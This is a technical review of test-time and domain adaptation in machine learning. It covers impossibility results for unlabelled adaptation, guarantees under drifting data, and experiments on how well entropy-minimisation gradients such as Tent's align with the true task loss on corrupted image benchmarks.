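Ben-David and colleagues also show that using the target inputs can increase the error. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The available classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, with an error of 10%. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. A popular method gives more weight to the source examples that resemble the target, which moves the threshold to 1. The learner receives the same data whether the target labels are all 1 or all 0, but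 the move reduces the target error from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

### Choosing whether to adapt

Unlabelled data may not be enough to tell even whether adapting is better than leaving the model alone, which is less than a user would need to know to find the best classifier. The two worlds of Jhawar and Wang from the previous section are an example. The table gives their full construction, in which the labels are 0 and 1.

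| Kind of input | Frequency | Original model predicts | Adapted model predicts | Chance of label 1, world A | Chance of label 1, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| x₂ | 25% | 0 | 1 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| x₃ | 30% | 0 | 0 | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In world A, the original model is wrong on 75% of x₁ inputs, 67.5% of x₂ inputs and 18.75% of x₃ inputs. Weighting these by frequency gives an overall error rate of 56.25%, compared with 25% for the adapted model. In world B, the same calculation gives 21% for the original model and 52.75% for the adapted one.

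Jhawar and Wang's Theorem 1 covers any two equally likely worlds that produce the same distribution of evidence but have different best actions. Besides the error rate of one half, it gives a lower bound on how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, on average. The bound is half the performance lost through the less harmful mistake, or about 16 percentage points of error in the example. Jhawar and Wang present the underlying argument as classical and apply it to the choice among adaptation methods.

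They also prove the converse, that a choice based only on the evidence can be optimal in every world compatible with that evidence if and only if those worlds share a best action. This condition is weaker than knowing the task optimum. Suppose the user in the running example can either keep the starting model at θ = 1 or move it to the proxy optimum. Keeping it gives a task loss of 0.32 in the plus world and 0.72 in the minus world, while moving it gives 0.02 in both, so the user should adapt even without being able to know where the task optimum is.

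If the model instead starts at θ = 0.1, leaving it there gives a loss of 0.005 in the plus world and 0.045 in the minus world, so whether adapting is better depends on which world is real. The same is true of any nonzero starting point between −0.4 and 0.4. Outside that range, adapting is better in both worlds.

### Estimating accuracy, and the bias itself

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked whether one can at least estimate a fixed classifier's accuracy on new data. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and of the target inputs, one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, uniquely determines the target label probabilities.

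In general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor. Suppose the available data are consistent with two different distributions of labels given inputs. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under the first distribution than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely, has a different error rate under each. The data cannot show which error rate is correct.

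Assumptions about the shift can determine a classifier's error, but different assumptions can give different errors. Take two equally common classes whose inputs are normally distributed around −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1. After the shift, 80% of inputs come from the distribution around −1 and 20% from the other. This could be label shift, in which only the class frequencies change and each class still produces the same distribution of inputs. A classifier that always predicts the class around −1 then has an error of 20%. It could also be covariate shift, in which each input keeps its old label probabilities, and the same classifier then has an error of 33.5%.

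Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier in an example of this form. This is too strong, because a classifier that uses only the sign of the input has an error of 15.9% under both explanations. The mistake comes from a sign error in one step of their derivation, and their general theorem does not depend on that step.

Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use inputs alone to set a useful upper limit on how much the label probabilities have changed. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) show this in Proposition 1 of *Certifying Whether to Adapt*. They design certificates that an adapted model has a lower target error than a baseline, and one version includes an allowance η for this change, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change).

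The proof compares two targets with the same inputs, after a source in which every label is 0. Every label is still 0 in one target and is 1 in the other, so the change is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Since the inputs are the same, a valid upper limit η on the change must be at least 1 for both targets, even though nothing has changed in the first. The certificate adds 2η to the estimated difference in error, which is at best −1, so it can never certify an improvement when η is ½ or more. Ariq and colleagues conclude that the limit must come from an assumption or from an audit with labels.

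The alignment bias ζ also cannot be determined from unlabelled data. If the labels in the running example are split evenly between +1 and −1, the task optimum coincides with the proxy optimum and ζ can be zero. If every label is +1, the task optimum is at θ = 1, and the smallest possible ζ for α = 0.5 is 0.5. The inputs are the same in both cases, so no test on unlabelled data can distinguish them. A user who relies on a guarantee that contains ζ needs some other reason to believe the value of ζ.

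### How common the bad cases are

The two-world argument rules out a guarantee for all tasks that satisfy the alignment inequality with given constants, but an algorithm can still succeed on a particular task. For example, an algorithm that always outputs θ = 0.2 reaches the task optimum in the plus world. If tasks like the minus world almost never occur, its failures there may not matter much.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object to worst-case analyses on these grounds. They assume covariate shift, draw the source, the target and the labelling rule from a probability distribution that the learner knows, and judge the learner by its average error.

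Average excess risk over tasks can be much lower than the worst case. Suppose the task optimum is normally distributed across tasks, centered on the proxy optimum at zero, with standard deviation 0.05. The proxy optimum then has an average excess risk of 0.00125, and its excess risk is within a target of ε = 0.01 on 99.5% of tasks. However, no algorithm can guarantee that target for every task whose optimum lies within 0.2 of zero.

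If the proxy tends to err in a known direction, the user can do better than the proxy optimum. Suppose nine tasks in ten are like the plus world and the rest are like the minus world. Setting θ to 0.16 reduces the average excess risk from 0.02 at the proxy optimum to 0.0072. Setting θ to 0.2 gives zero excess risk on nine tasks in ten.

Both improvements depend on knowing how often each kind of task occurs, which a learner cannot infer from one deployment's unlabelled inputs. Averaging does not remove the obstacle either. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on any learner's error, and this bound increases with how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data. If the plus and minus worlds are equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after any number of inputs, and the lowest possible average excess risk is 0.02, the same as in the worst case.

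Experience suggests that many real shifts are far from the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues assume that domain adaptation works in practice and use their theorems to motivate a search for the assumptions that explain its success. Garg and colleagues follow their impossibility result with a method for estimating target error that often works. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source examples below it equals the source error rate, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

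## Guarantees when the data keep shifting

The results so far concern one shift followed by a stable distribution. But when a car drives from sunshine into rain and then into a tunnel, the data keep shifting. Zhou and colleagues approximate such a data stream with one that changes only occasionally, then add the approximation error to the excess risk.

### Cutting the stream into segments

They again measure change by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the data must move. Moving every input by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and moving a tenth of the inputs by 1 can give the same distance. Labels count as part of the data, so a change in the right answers adds to the distance even if the inputs stay the same.

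The total drift V is the sum of the distances between successive distributions. Zhou and colleagues cut the stream into segments by choosing a resolution Δ and taking the first distribution as an anchor. As soon as the current distribution is more than Δ/2 from the anchor, it becomes the new anchor and a new segment begins. The approximate stream replaces every distribution in a segment with that segment's anchor, so it is never more than Δ/2 from the real one.

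Each new segment requires more than Δ/2 of drift, so there are at most 2V/Δ changes of segment, rounded up. For example, if the inputs drift steadily by a total distance of V = 1, a resolution of Δ = 0.2 gives at most 10 changes. The segments are used only in the proof, and the model runs the same update loop throughout. The segments can't be computed from unlabelled data because the distance depends on the labels.

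### From one recovery to the whole stream

For a stream of T steps, Zhou and colleagues average the probability of failure over all the steps, where a failure is an excess risk above ε. The reference level is still the task loss at the proxy optimum, which now moves with the data. A problem is (ε, ρ)-learnable if some algorithm keeps this average at or below ρ. Their Theorem 4.3 gives

ρ ≤ δ + (number of segments × τ)/T,

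where τ is the recovery time on a segment. The proof writes off the first τ steps of every segment as certain failures. Every other step fails with probability at most δ.

In a stream of 10,000 steps with 10 segments, τ = 200 and δ = 0.05, recovery takes up at most 2,000 steps, or 20% of the stream, and adding 5% gives a bound of 25%. Applying the 5% only to the other 8,000 steps lowers the bound to 24%. The bound allows the model to fail for 200 steps in a row after every change of segment.

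### Drift and bias draw on the same budget

Recovery on a segment concerns the anchor distribution, but the user cares about the real one. Moving from one to the other changes the task loss at fixed parameters by at most Lₓ times the distance, where Lₓ limits how fast the loss changes as the data move. The reference level changes by up to this amount too, and by a further amount because the proxy optimum itself moves. That movement is at most L∇/μ times the distance, where L∇ limits how fast the proxy gradient changes with the data, and it can change the task loss by G times as much. Since the distance is at most Δ/2, all these effects together are at most ΛΔ, with

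Λ = Lₓ + GL∇/μ.

To meet the target ε on the real stream, the model must therefore reach the stricter target ε′ = ε − ΛΔ on each segment, and τ in Theorem 4.3 is the time to reach ε′. Putting ε′ into the feasibility condition gives

ζ/(αμ) ≤ (ε − ΛΔ)δ/2.

The table shows the effect for α = 0.5, μ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

| Allowance for drift, ΛΔ | Target left for recovery, ε′ | Largest bias ζ |
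|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |
| 0.10 | 0 | no guarantee |

Solving the condition for ε gives ε ≥ ΛΔ + 2ζ/(αμδ), so requiring higher reliability (smaller δ) increases the bias term, 2ζ/(αμδ), but not the drift term, ΛΔ. Only the single-shift proof for the fixed-step loop needs this condition. Theorem 4.3 takes τ as given and applies to any algorithm that achieves it.

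Zhou and colleagues also require that no single step moves the distribution by more than Δ/2. Combined with ε > ΛΔ, this requirement excludes the abrupt shifts that their framework is meant to cover. By the reasoning above, a jump of Δ/2 raises the excess risk by at most ΛΔ, so a model at the proxy optimum still meets the target immediately after the largest permitted jump. The proof of Theorem 4.3 never uses the requirement. Without it, a larger jump only lengthens the recovery time, which grows logarithmically with the size of the jump.

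### Choosing the resolution

A larger Δ cuts the stream into fewer segments, each with its own recovery period, but it approximates the stream less closely and leaves a stricter target ε′, which takes longer to reach. In the single-shift theorem, τ grows roughly as 1/ε′. Suppose τ = 10/ε′, with ε = 0.1, Λ = 1, V = 0.225, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 steps.

| Resolution Δ | Segments, at most | τ | Bound on ρ |
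|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 111 | 56% |
| 0.025 | 19 | 133 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 200 | 25% |
| 0.075 | 7 | 400 | 33% |
| 0.09 | 6 | 1,000 | 65% |

The middle row is the earlier example. For a stream with many segments, the share of time spent recovering is proportional to 1/(Δ(ε − ΛΔ)), which is smallest at Δ = ε/(2Λ). This choice allots half of the target ε to drift, which also halves the bias that the condition tolerates. The share is then proportional to V/(Tε²), so halving ε quadruples it.

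### Recovery on each segment is an assumption

Theorem 4.3 assumes that the algorithm recovers within τ steps on every segment of the real stream. Zhou and colleagues state in their appendix that they do not derive this assumption from the single-shift theorem. That theorem requires batches from a fixed distribution, but the real batches keep drifting within a segment.

One way to close the gap is to treat the drift within a segment as extra bias. The expected proxy gradient on the real data differs from the one at the anchor by at most L∇Δ/2, which can lower its inner product with the task gradient by up to GL∇Δ/2. The single-shift proof then works with ζ + GL∇Δ/2 in place of ζ, but the feasibility condition now restricts drift as tightly as bias. In the example above, suppose α = 0.5, μ = 1, GL∇ = 0.5 and the proxy itself has no bias. The condition then requires Δ to be below 0.0048, which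 allows 96 segments and raises the bound above 100%, so the 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption.

The theorem also assumes that the same α and ζ hold for the whole stream within one fixed region around the original model, and that the parameters stay in that region. But long adaptation can move a model far from its starting point. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses a benchmark of 7.5 million inputs whose corruption keeps changing, on which methods such as Tent struggle. Its method monitors the model's predictions for signs of drift and resets the model before they collapse. In nine runs of a million inputs each, it was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than RDumb, the resetting method it extends.

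### Dynamic regret

Theorem 4.6 converts a bound on failures into a bound on dynamic regret, the total excess risk over all steps relative to a reference that moves with the data. If the excess risk never exceeds M, then

expected regret ≤ T(ε + Mρ),

because a step contributes at most ε when it meets the target and at most M when it fails. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.25 and M = 1, the regret over 10,000 steps is at most 3,500. Zhou and colleagues also assume that excess risk is never negative, which contradicts their own Lemma D.1, but this bound doesn't need the assumption.

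If the data drift at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the permitted number of segments. The share of time spent recovering therefore stays the same as T grows. ε cannot shrink to zero either, because it must exceed ΛΔ and a smaller Δ means more segments. The bound on regret is therefore a constant times T.

In the running example, suppose the mean of the inputs rises by 0.001 per step and the task optimum stays 0.2 above it. With exact gradients and η = 0.1/10 = 0.01, θ settles 0.1 below the moving proxy optimum and therefore 0.3 below the task optimum. The excess risk is ½(0.3)² − 0.02 = 0.025 at every step, so regret grows as 0.025T. If the mean falls at the same rate instead, θ settles 0.1 above the proxy optimum, only 0.1 from the task optimum, and regret is −0.015T.

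Zhou and colleagues conclude that persistent shifts "force linear regret", but Theorem 4.6 cannot show this because it gives only an upper bound. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) proves a worst-case lower bound for algorithms that receive noisy gradients of the true loss. The paper measures drift by summing the largest change in that loss at each step. Some algorithms can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if this total does too, but none can if the total is proportional to T. The lower bound should carry over to test-time adaptation, because the proxy is allowed to have the same gradient as the task loss.

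For strongly convex losses, Besbes and colleagues show that the best regret guarantee is of order √(VT), compared with log T when nothing changes. The segment-based argument gives a weaker guarantee. Assuming an unbiased proxy and recovery on each segment, the best choices of Δ, δ and ε give regret of order V^(1/4)T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. For V = 1 and T = 10,000, the two bounds are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

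Regret relative to the task optimum can grow linearly even without drift. In the plus and minus worlds of the previous section, every algorithm has an average excess risk of at least 0.02 per step in one of the two, which adds up to at least 200 over 10,000 steps.

### Ada-ReAlign

*Test-time Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments via Adaptive Representation Alignment* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes Ada-ReAlign, an algorithm designed for drifting data. It stores the mean and covariance of the network's features on the training data. After deployment, it adjusts the network so that the features of new data have a similar mean and covariance. This is meant to let the original classifier work on the new data.

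A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean, while a long history mixes in outdated data. Ada-ReAlign therefore runs several copies of the model that restart from the original at different intervals, one every step, one every 2 steps, one every 4 steps, and so on. A second algorithm combines their outputs, giving more weight to the copies that have recently matched the stored statistics best.

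Zhang and colleagues prove that the dynamic regret is at most of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the largest changes in the mismatch between the two sets of statistics. They assume that the losses and gradients are bounded. They also assume that the model and loss are convex, which is not true of a deep network. They need no alignment condition because the regret in their theorem is the excess mismatch, not the excess task loss.

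Matching the features' original mean and variance perfectly can still make the classifier less accurate. Suppose two equally common classes have features centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviation 0.5, and the classifier predicts the class from the feature's sign. It is wrong 2.3% of the time. If the first class later makes up 80% of the data, the mean falls to −0.6. Restoring the original mean and variance then moves many inputs of the first class across the boundary, and the error rises to 17%.

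Their experiments used corrupted CIFAR-10 images in batches of ten, and the corruption changed every ten batches. The table gives error rates for changes in severity alone and for changes in type.

| Method | Severity changes | Type changes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.5% | 32.7% |
| Tent, restarted at every batch | 18.5% | 28.2% |
| Tent, never restarted | 15.4% | 34.2% |
| Ada-ReAlign | 11.8% | 21.1% |

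Keeping earlier updates helped Tent when shifts in the data were mild but hurt it when they were abrupt. On wildlife photographs, which vary naturally with place and time, Ada-ReAlign halved the unadapted model's error, from 47.2% to 23.6%.

### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a method that uses hard pseudo-labels. The current classifier labels the newest data, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process repeats at the next stage of the drift.

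Instead of alignment, the theorem assumes that the data shift only a short way between stages compared with the margin, which is the distance a classifier is trained to keep between its boundary and the data. The Wasserstein-infinity distance measures this shift by the furthest that any input must move, rather than the average. If every input moves less than the margin, the old classifier still correctly labels those it had classified correctly with a full margin. The theorem also requires fixed class frequencies, a good linear classifier at every stage and a good starting model.

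Errors can still compound. With unlimited data, each stage multiplies the bound on the loss by 2/(1 − r), where r is the shift divided by the margin. The bound also includes one extra factor of the same size. If r is ½, each factor is 4, so a starting loss of 1% gives a bound of 64% after two stages. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. However, if each class has a round Gaussian distribution, a classifier that starts nearly optimal will be optimal at every later stage, given unlimited unlabelled data.

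In an experiment on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, a network trained on nearly upright digits was 32% accurate on the most rotated ones. Self-training directly on those digits gave 33%, while self-training in stages on increasingly rotated digits gave 88%. When the stages instead swapped a twentieth of the upright digits at a time for fully rotated ones, accuracy was only 33.5%.

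Each stage of the mixture covers only a twentieth of the Wasserstein-1 distance from start to finish, so it would count as gradual drift under the segmentation that Zhou and colleagues use. But a small drift in Wasserstein-1 distance does not ensure that a model's own predictions remain a useful guide. Zhou and colleagues rely on the alignment condition for that.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exponential bound with a sum. For T stages with n unlabelled inputs each, the final error is at most the starting error plus terms of order (path length) + T/√n + 1/√(nT), where the path length is the total Wasserstein distance between successive stages. Adding stages increases T/√n but reduces 1/√(nT), so there is a best number of stages, much as there is a best Δ. In the experiments reported in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual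 Domain Adaptation* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of intermediate stages, but the gains levelled off.

The bound of He and colleagues does not explain why adapting helps. By their Lemma 1, any fixed classifier's error changes between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them. The direct distance from the first distribution to the last is at most the length of the path, so a model that never adapts satisfies a bound of the same form, without the sampling terms.

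## Measured alignment in image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues measured the alignment of Tent's entropy loss on labelled benchmarks. They used the labels, which Tent never received, to compute the cross-entropy gradient, and they report the ratio

⟨∇entropy, ∇cross-entropy⟩ / ‖∇cross-entropy‖².

A positive ratio means a small enough gradient step on the entropy also lowers the cross-entropy. The size of the ratio is harder to interpret, because it depends on both the relative lengths of the gradients and the angle between them.

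Dividing the alignment inequality by the squared length of the task gradient shows only that the ratio is at least α − ζ/‖∇ℓ‖², so the ratio is not an estimate of α either. In the running example, the inequality holds everywhere with α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02, but the ratio is θ/(θ − 0.2), which is 1.25 at θ = 1, 3 at θ = 0.3 and −1 at θ = 0.1. The ratio grows as the model approaches the task optimum, because the task gradient shrinks proportionally faster than the proxy gradient, and changes sign when the model passes the optimum.

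### Tent on three benchmarks

Like CIFAR-10-C, the other two benchmarks apply 15 types of corruption to standard photographs. CIFAR-100-C has 100 classes and ImageNet-C has 1,000. The table gives averages over the corruption types.

| Benchmark | Ratio | Accuracy gain from Tent (points) | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | 23.0 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.171 | 14.7 | 15 of 15 |
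| CIFAR-100-C | 0.705 | 14.1 | 15 of 15 |

The ratio is positive on every benchmark, and Tent helps on every corruption. Across these datasets, the smaller the ratio, the larger the gain, whereas Zhou and colleagues say that stronger alignment goes with larger gains.

One likely reason is that much of Tent's gain comes from recomputing the normalisation layers' means and variances, as it did in Tent's original CIFAR-10 tests, and not from the entropy gradient. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) measured the two contributions separately on CIFAR-10-C, and *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) did so on ImageNet-C, both at the highest of the five corruption severities.

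| Accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 79.6% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 81.4% | 42.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the entropy steps contributed about 2 of the 25 points. On ImageNet-C they contributed 11 of 25.

Zhou and colleagues do not say what baseline they measured their gains against. On CIFAR-10-C it was almost certainly the unadapted model, because a gain of 23 points on top of 79.6% would exceed 100%. If so, their ratio for CIFAR-10-C describes Tent's entropy steps, which produced only a small share of the improvement. The entropy steps contribute more on ImageNet-C, where the ratio is also larger, so the ratio may predict their separate contribution better than it predicts the total gain. Two datasets from different experiments are too few to establish this.

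### Streams sorted by class

Zhou and colleagues then rearranged ImageNet-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. They controlled the clustering with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions. A smaller concentration β makes the proportions more unequal and the correlation between successive images stronger.

| β | Ratio | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved |
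|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stream | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

Within this one dataset, higher ratios do correspond to larger gains, much as gradient agreement tracked improvement in Sun and colleagues' scatter plot. The average ratio is also positive where adaptation succeeds on average and negative where it collapses. Its sign is less reliable for individual corruptions. At β = 0.01 the average ratio was positive, but Tent failed to improve performance on three of the fifteen corruptions.

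The experiment does not isolate the effect of the entropy gradient. Sorting the stream also distorts the means and variances that Tent computes from each batch, and this distortion alone can ruin a classifier's accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues let Tent adapt for about 20 batches and then froze the model. Accuracy fell from 32% during adaptation to 0.1% after freezing, which is chance level for a thousand classes. They attribute the collapse to the frozen model's running averages of the normalisation statistics, which were computed from too few batches. Another gradient-based method, SHOT-IM, kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32% after freezing. A run on the sorted stream with recomputed statistics and no entropy steps would show how much of the 12.7-point loss the gradient caused.

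The feasibility condition also remains untested. Zhou and colleagues call the reversal "a concrete empirical instance" of it, but the condition compares ζ/(αμ) with εδ/2, and they never estimate ζ. A negative ratio does imply some bias. Where the ratio is −0.028, the alignment inequality requires ζ to be at least (α + 0.028)‖∇ℓ‖². The size of this bound depends on the length of the task gradient, which they do not report. A positive average ratio puts no upper limit on ζ, because the proxy can still be misleading at other parameter settings, as it is between θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 in the running example.

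### How a one-class batch reverses the gradient

A batch of two images is enough to reverse the gradient. Suppose a network classifies images as A or B, and a positive score favours A. The network normalises the scores in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies them by a scale that starts at 1, and adds a shift that starts at 0. Tent adapts scales and shifts of this kind.

| | One image of each class | Both images of class A |
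|---|---|---|
| Scores before normalisation | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Scores after normalisation | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Entropy gradient (scale, shift) | (−0.20, 0) | (−0.20, 0) |
| Cross-entropy gradient (scale, shift) | (−0.27, 0) | (0.23, −0.50) |
| Ratio | 0.73 | −0.15 |

In the mixed batch, both predictions are right, and raising the scale makes them more confident, so the two gradients agree. In the one-class batch, both raw scores correctly favour A, but normalisation subtracts their average of 2, which moves the second image to the wrong side. The entropy gradient depends only on the normalised scores, which are the same as in the mixed batch, so it still raises the scale and now makes a wrong prediction more confident. Following the cross-entropy gradient would instead reduce the scale and add a positive shift, which would restore part of the average that normalisation removed.

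A deep network normalises many features in many layers, so the effect in practice will be less tidy. But the example departs from the theory because it contains no noise, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat correlation as extra noise that leaves the gradient's average direction unchanged. Their expected proxy loss is an average of losses on individual inputs. With batch normalisation, however, the loss on one image depends on the other images in its batch, so sorting the stream changes the function that the model minimises. Smaller steps will not correct that, and a larger batch helps only if it brings in more classes.

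Class imbalance can cause problems even without batch normalisation, once every image in a batch has the same top class. *CAMA* (2026) proves that the average probability of that class is then at least exp(−h), where h is the average entropy, because the largest probability in a single prediction is never below the exponential of minus its entropy. At h = 0.1, the average probability is at least 90%, and it approaches 100% as h approaches zero. A gradient step on the scores themselves also widens the top class's lead, so every image keeps the same top class.

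If all the images belong to that class, this outcome is correct for the batch, but the changes to the shared parameters can later bias predictions toward that class on images of other classes. The proof that the top class keeps its lead assumes that each image's scores can change independently. Tent changes parameters shared across images, so the proof does not guarantee that the top class keeps its lead under Tent.

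Low entropy is a poor warning sign of collapse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Entropy*, adapted a network to noisy ImageNet images and compared its prediction for each image with its predictions for 256 neighbouring points in feature space. Entropy fell to about the same level whether or not the classes were balanced, but the neighbours' predictions differed from the image's much more often in the imbalanced stream. Adapting only on images with low entropy but inconsistent neighbours still led to collapse.

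### Confident mistakes

Alignment can also be lost for reasons other than imbalance. In *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the unsupervised and supervised gradients, which does not depend on their lengths. They measured this before adaptation, on networks from which they had removed some of the channels to save memory. For ResNet-18, the smaller of their two architectures, the unsupervised method was SAR, a variant of entropy minimisation that skips images with very uncertain predictions.

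On CIFAR-10-C, the cosine was positive for lightly compressed networks and turned negative once pruning had removed roughly half of the parameters. On ImageNet-C, it was already negative at 1% compression, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a positive ratio for Tent on the same benchmark. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in compression, SAR's filtering and other respects. They show that whether alignment is positive on a benchmark depends on the model and method as well as the data.

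Corti and colleagues traced the negative cosine to images that the network classified wrongly but confidently. SAR's filter lets these images through because their entropy is low. When they used the true labels to exclude all misclassified images, the cosine rose to about 0.9. This experiment is the most direct evidence on the cause of the misalignment because it changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

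They also describe a milder failure, in which the entropy gradient vanishes because every class has the same probability and there is no leading class to favor. With two classes at 50% each, the entropy's slope with respect to the score gap is zero, while the cross-entropy slope has size 0.5. Compression pushed many predictions toward this uniform state, most clearly on CIFAR-10-C.

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, used Tent to adapt the network on the rest, and tested it on separate images. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.9 points.

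Learning from wrong predictions is therefore not always harmful. The two results are compatible if the harm depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. Press and colleagues removed the correctly classified images, which made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole set. The remaining, misclassified images must therefore have had an average entropy of about 3.65, which means their predictions were quite uncertain. The gains also fit the earlier point about shared parameters, since an image can help to adapt them even when its prediction is wrong.

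*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains the harmful mistakes geometrically. A classifier's last layer has a weight vector for each class, and after training, an image's features point roughly along the vector of its true class. On corrupted ImageNet images that the network misclassified, the features had moved away from the true class's vector and toward the predicted class's. The difference between the features' distances to these two vectors grew with the severity of the corruption, so a proxy built on the model's own predictions is least reliable where the model most needs correcting.

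Researchers have also blamed collapse on a few images with very large gradients, as Niu and coauthors proposed when they introduced SAR in 2023. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) tests this explanation on medical images, ranked by the length of their gradients before any update. Removing the images with the longest gradients did not prevent collapse, and keeping them did no damage in runs that otherwise succeeded. The paper concludes that long gradients are an effect of collapse and that the cause is the geometry of the features. This fits Corti and colleagues' finding that the gradient's direction mattered and that the harmful images were the confidently wrong ones.

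Entropy can also fall in ways that have little to do with the task. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two such shortcuts. The network can enlarge all its scores, or it can shift them all toward one dominant class. Enlarging the scores leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the mistakes more confident, as raising the scale did in the two-image example. Both shortcuts are a greater risk with weaker starting models, whose entropy gradients are less reliable.

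### Early gains that reverse

A ratio measured at one moment does not show how long the agreement lasts. Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 iterations on several corrupted versions of ImageNet. Accuracy rose and then fell, and the turning point depended on the data.

In both phases, the network's features for the test images gathered into tighter clusters in more than 98% of cases. During the first phase, the clusters stayed close to the average features of the training classes. Later they moved away, and the further they moved, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). A classifier whose last layer is still fitted to the old positions will misclassify features that have moved, however tightly they cluster.

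The running example followed the same pattern, improving for 15 updates and then getting worse. Press and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their evidence that alignment decays is indirect. Falling accuracy suggests that the entropy updates had started to increase the task's cross-entropy loss, although accuracy can fall even while cross-entropy improves.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) reports a similar reversal when the same data is repeated. RoTTA, a method designed for correlated streams, was run through CIFAR-10-C 20 times. Its error was lower than the unadapted model's in the first few passes, but it kept rising and eventually became higher. Each pass used the same test set, so harder data cannot explain the increase.

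Collapse here means that a model stops predicting some classes that still occur. The analysis uses a model with two equally common classes, whose features are centred at −1 and 1. The classifier keeps a running mean for each class, starting from the correct values. It labels each input and moves the mean of the assigned class toward that input.

Suppose that 10% of the inputs the model labels negative are really positive. The inputs labelled negative then average 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the negative mean drifts from −1 to −0.8 and stops there. A constant error rate therefore causes a limited bias, and the model collapses only if the error rate keeps rising. Hoang and colleagues prove that the model stops predicting the positive class if and only if the error rate among its negative labels reaches the share of positives in the data, which is one half here. The negative mean then settles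 at 0, the centre of all the data.

The theorem by Hoang and colleagues explains how persistent pseudo-label errors add up to a collapse. It takes the error rates as given and does not derive them from an imbalanced stream. These errors could reinforce themselves, since a negative mean closer to the positive class captures more positive inputs, but the proof does not model this. In the simulation, Hoang and colleagues produced the errors by deliberately flipping correct labels, to imitate severe shifts or batches with few classes. The theorem does not cover entropy.

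### When Tent helps and when it harms

Tent does not collapse in every long run. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran it on 256 batches, cycling through six severe corruptions without resetting the model, and found no lasting decline. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. Their test was much shorter than that of Press and colleagues, which ran for 50,000 iterations.

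The main experiment covered all 15 corruptions at five severities, with a fresh model for each of the 75 combinations. The average benefit of the entropy steps grew with severity.

| Severity | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics only | Tent | Added by entropy steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 1.1 |
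| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 1.9 |

Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 combinations, all of them mild or moderate changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on these, but a user deciding whether to adapt would need labels to confirm that. The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, for example, Tent lost 1.1 points, and recomputing the statistics alone accounted for 0.8 of them.

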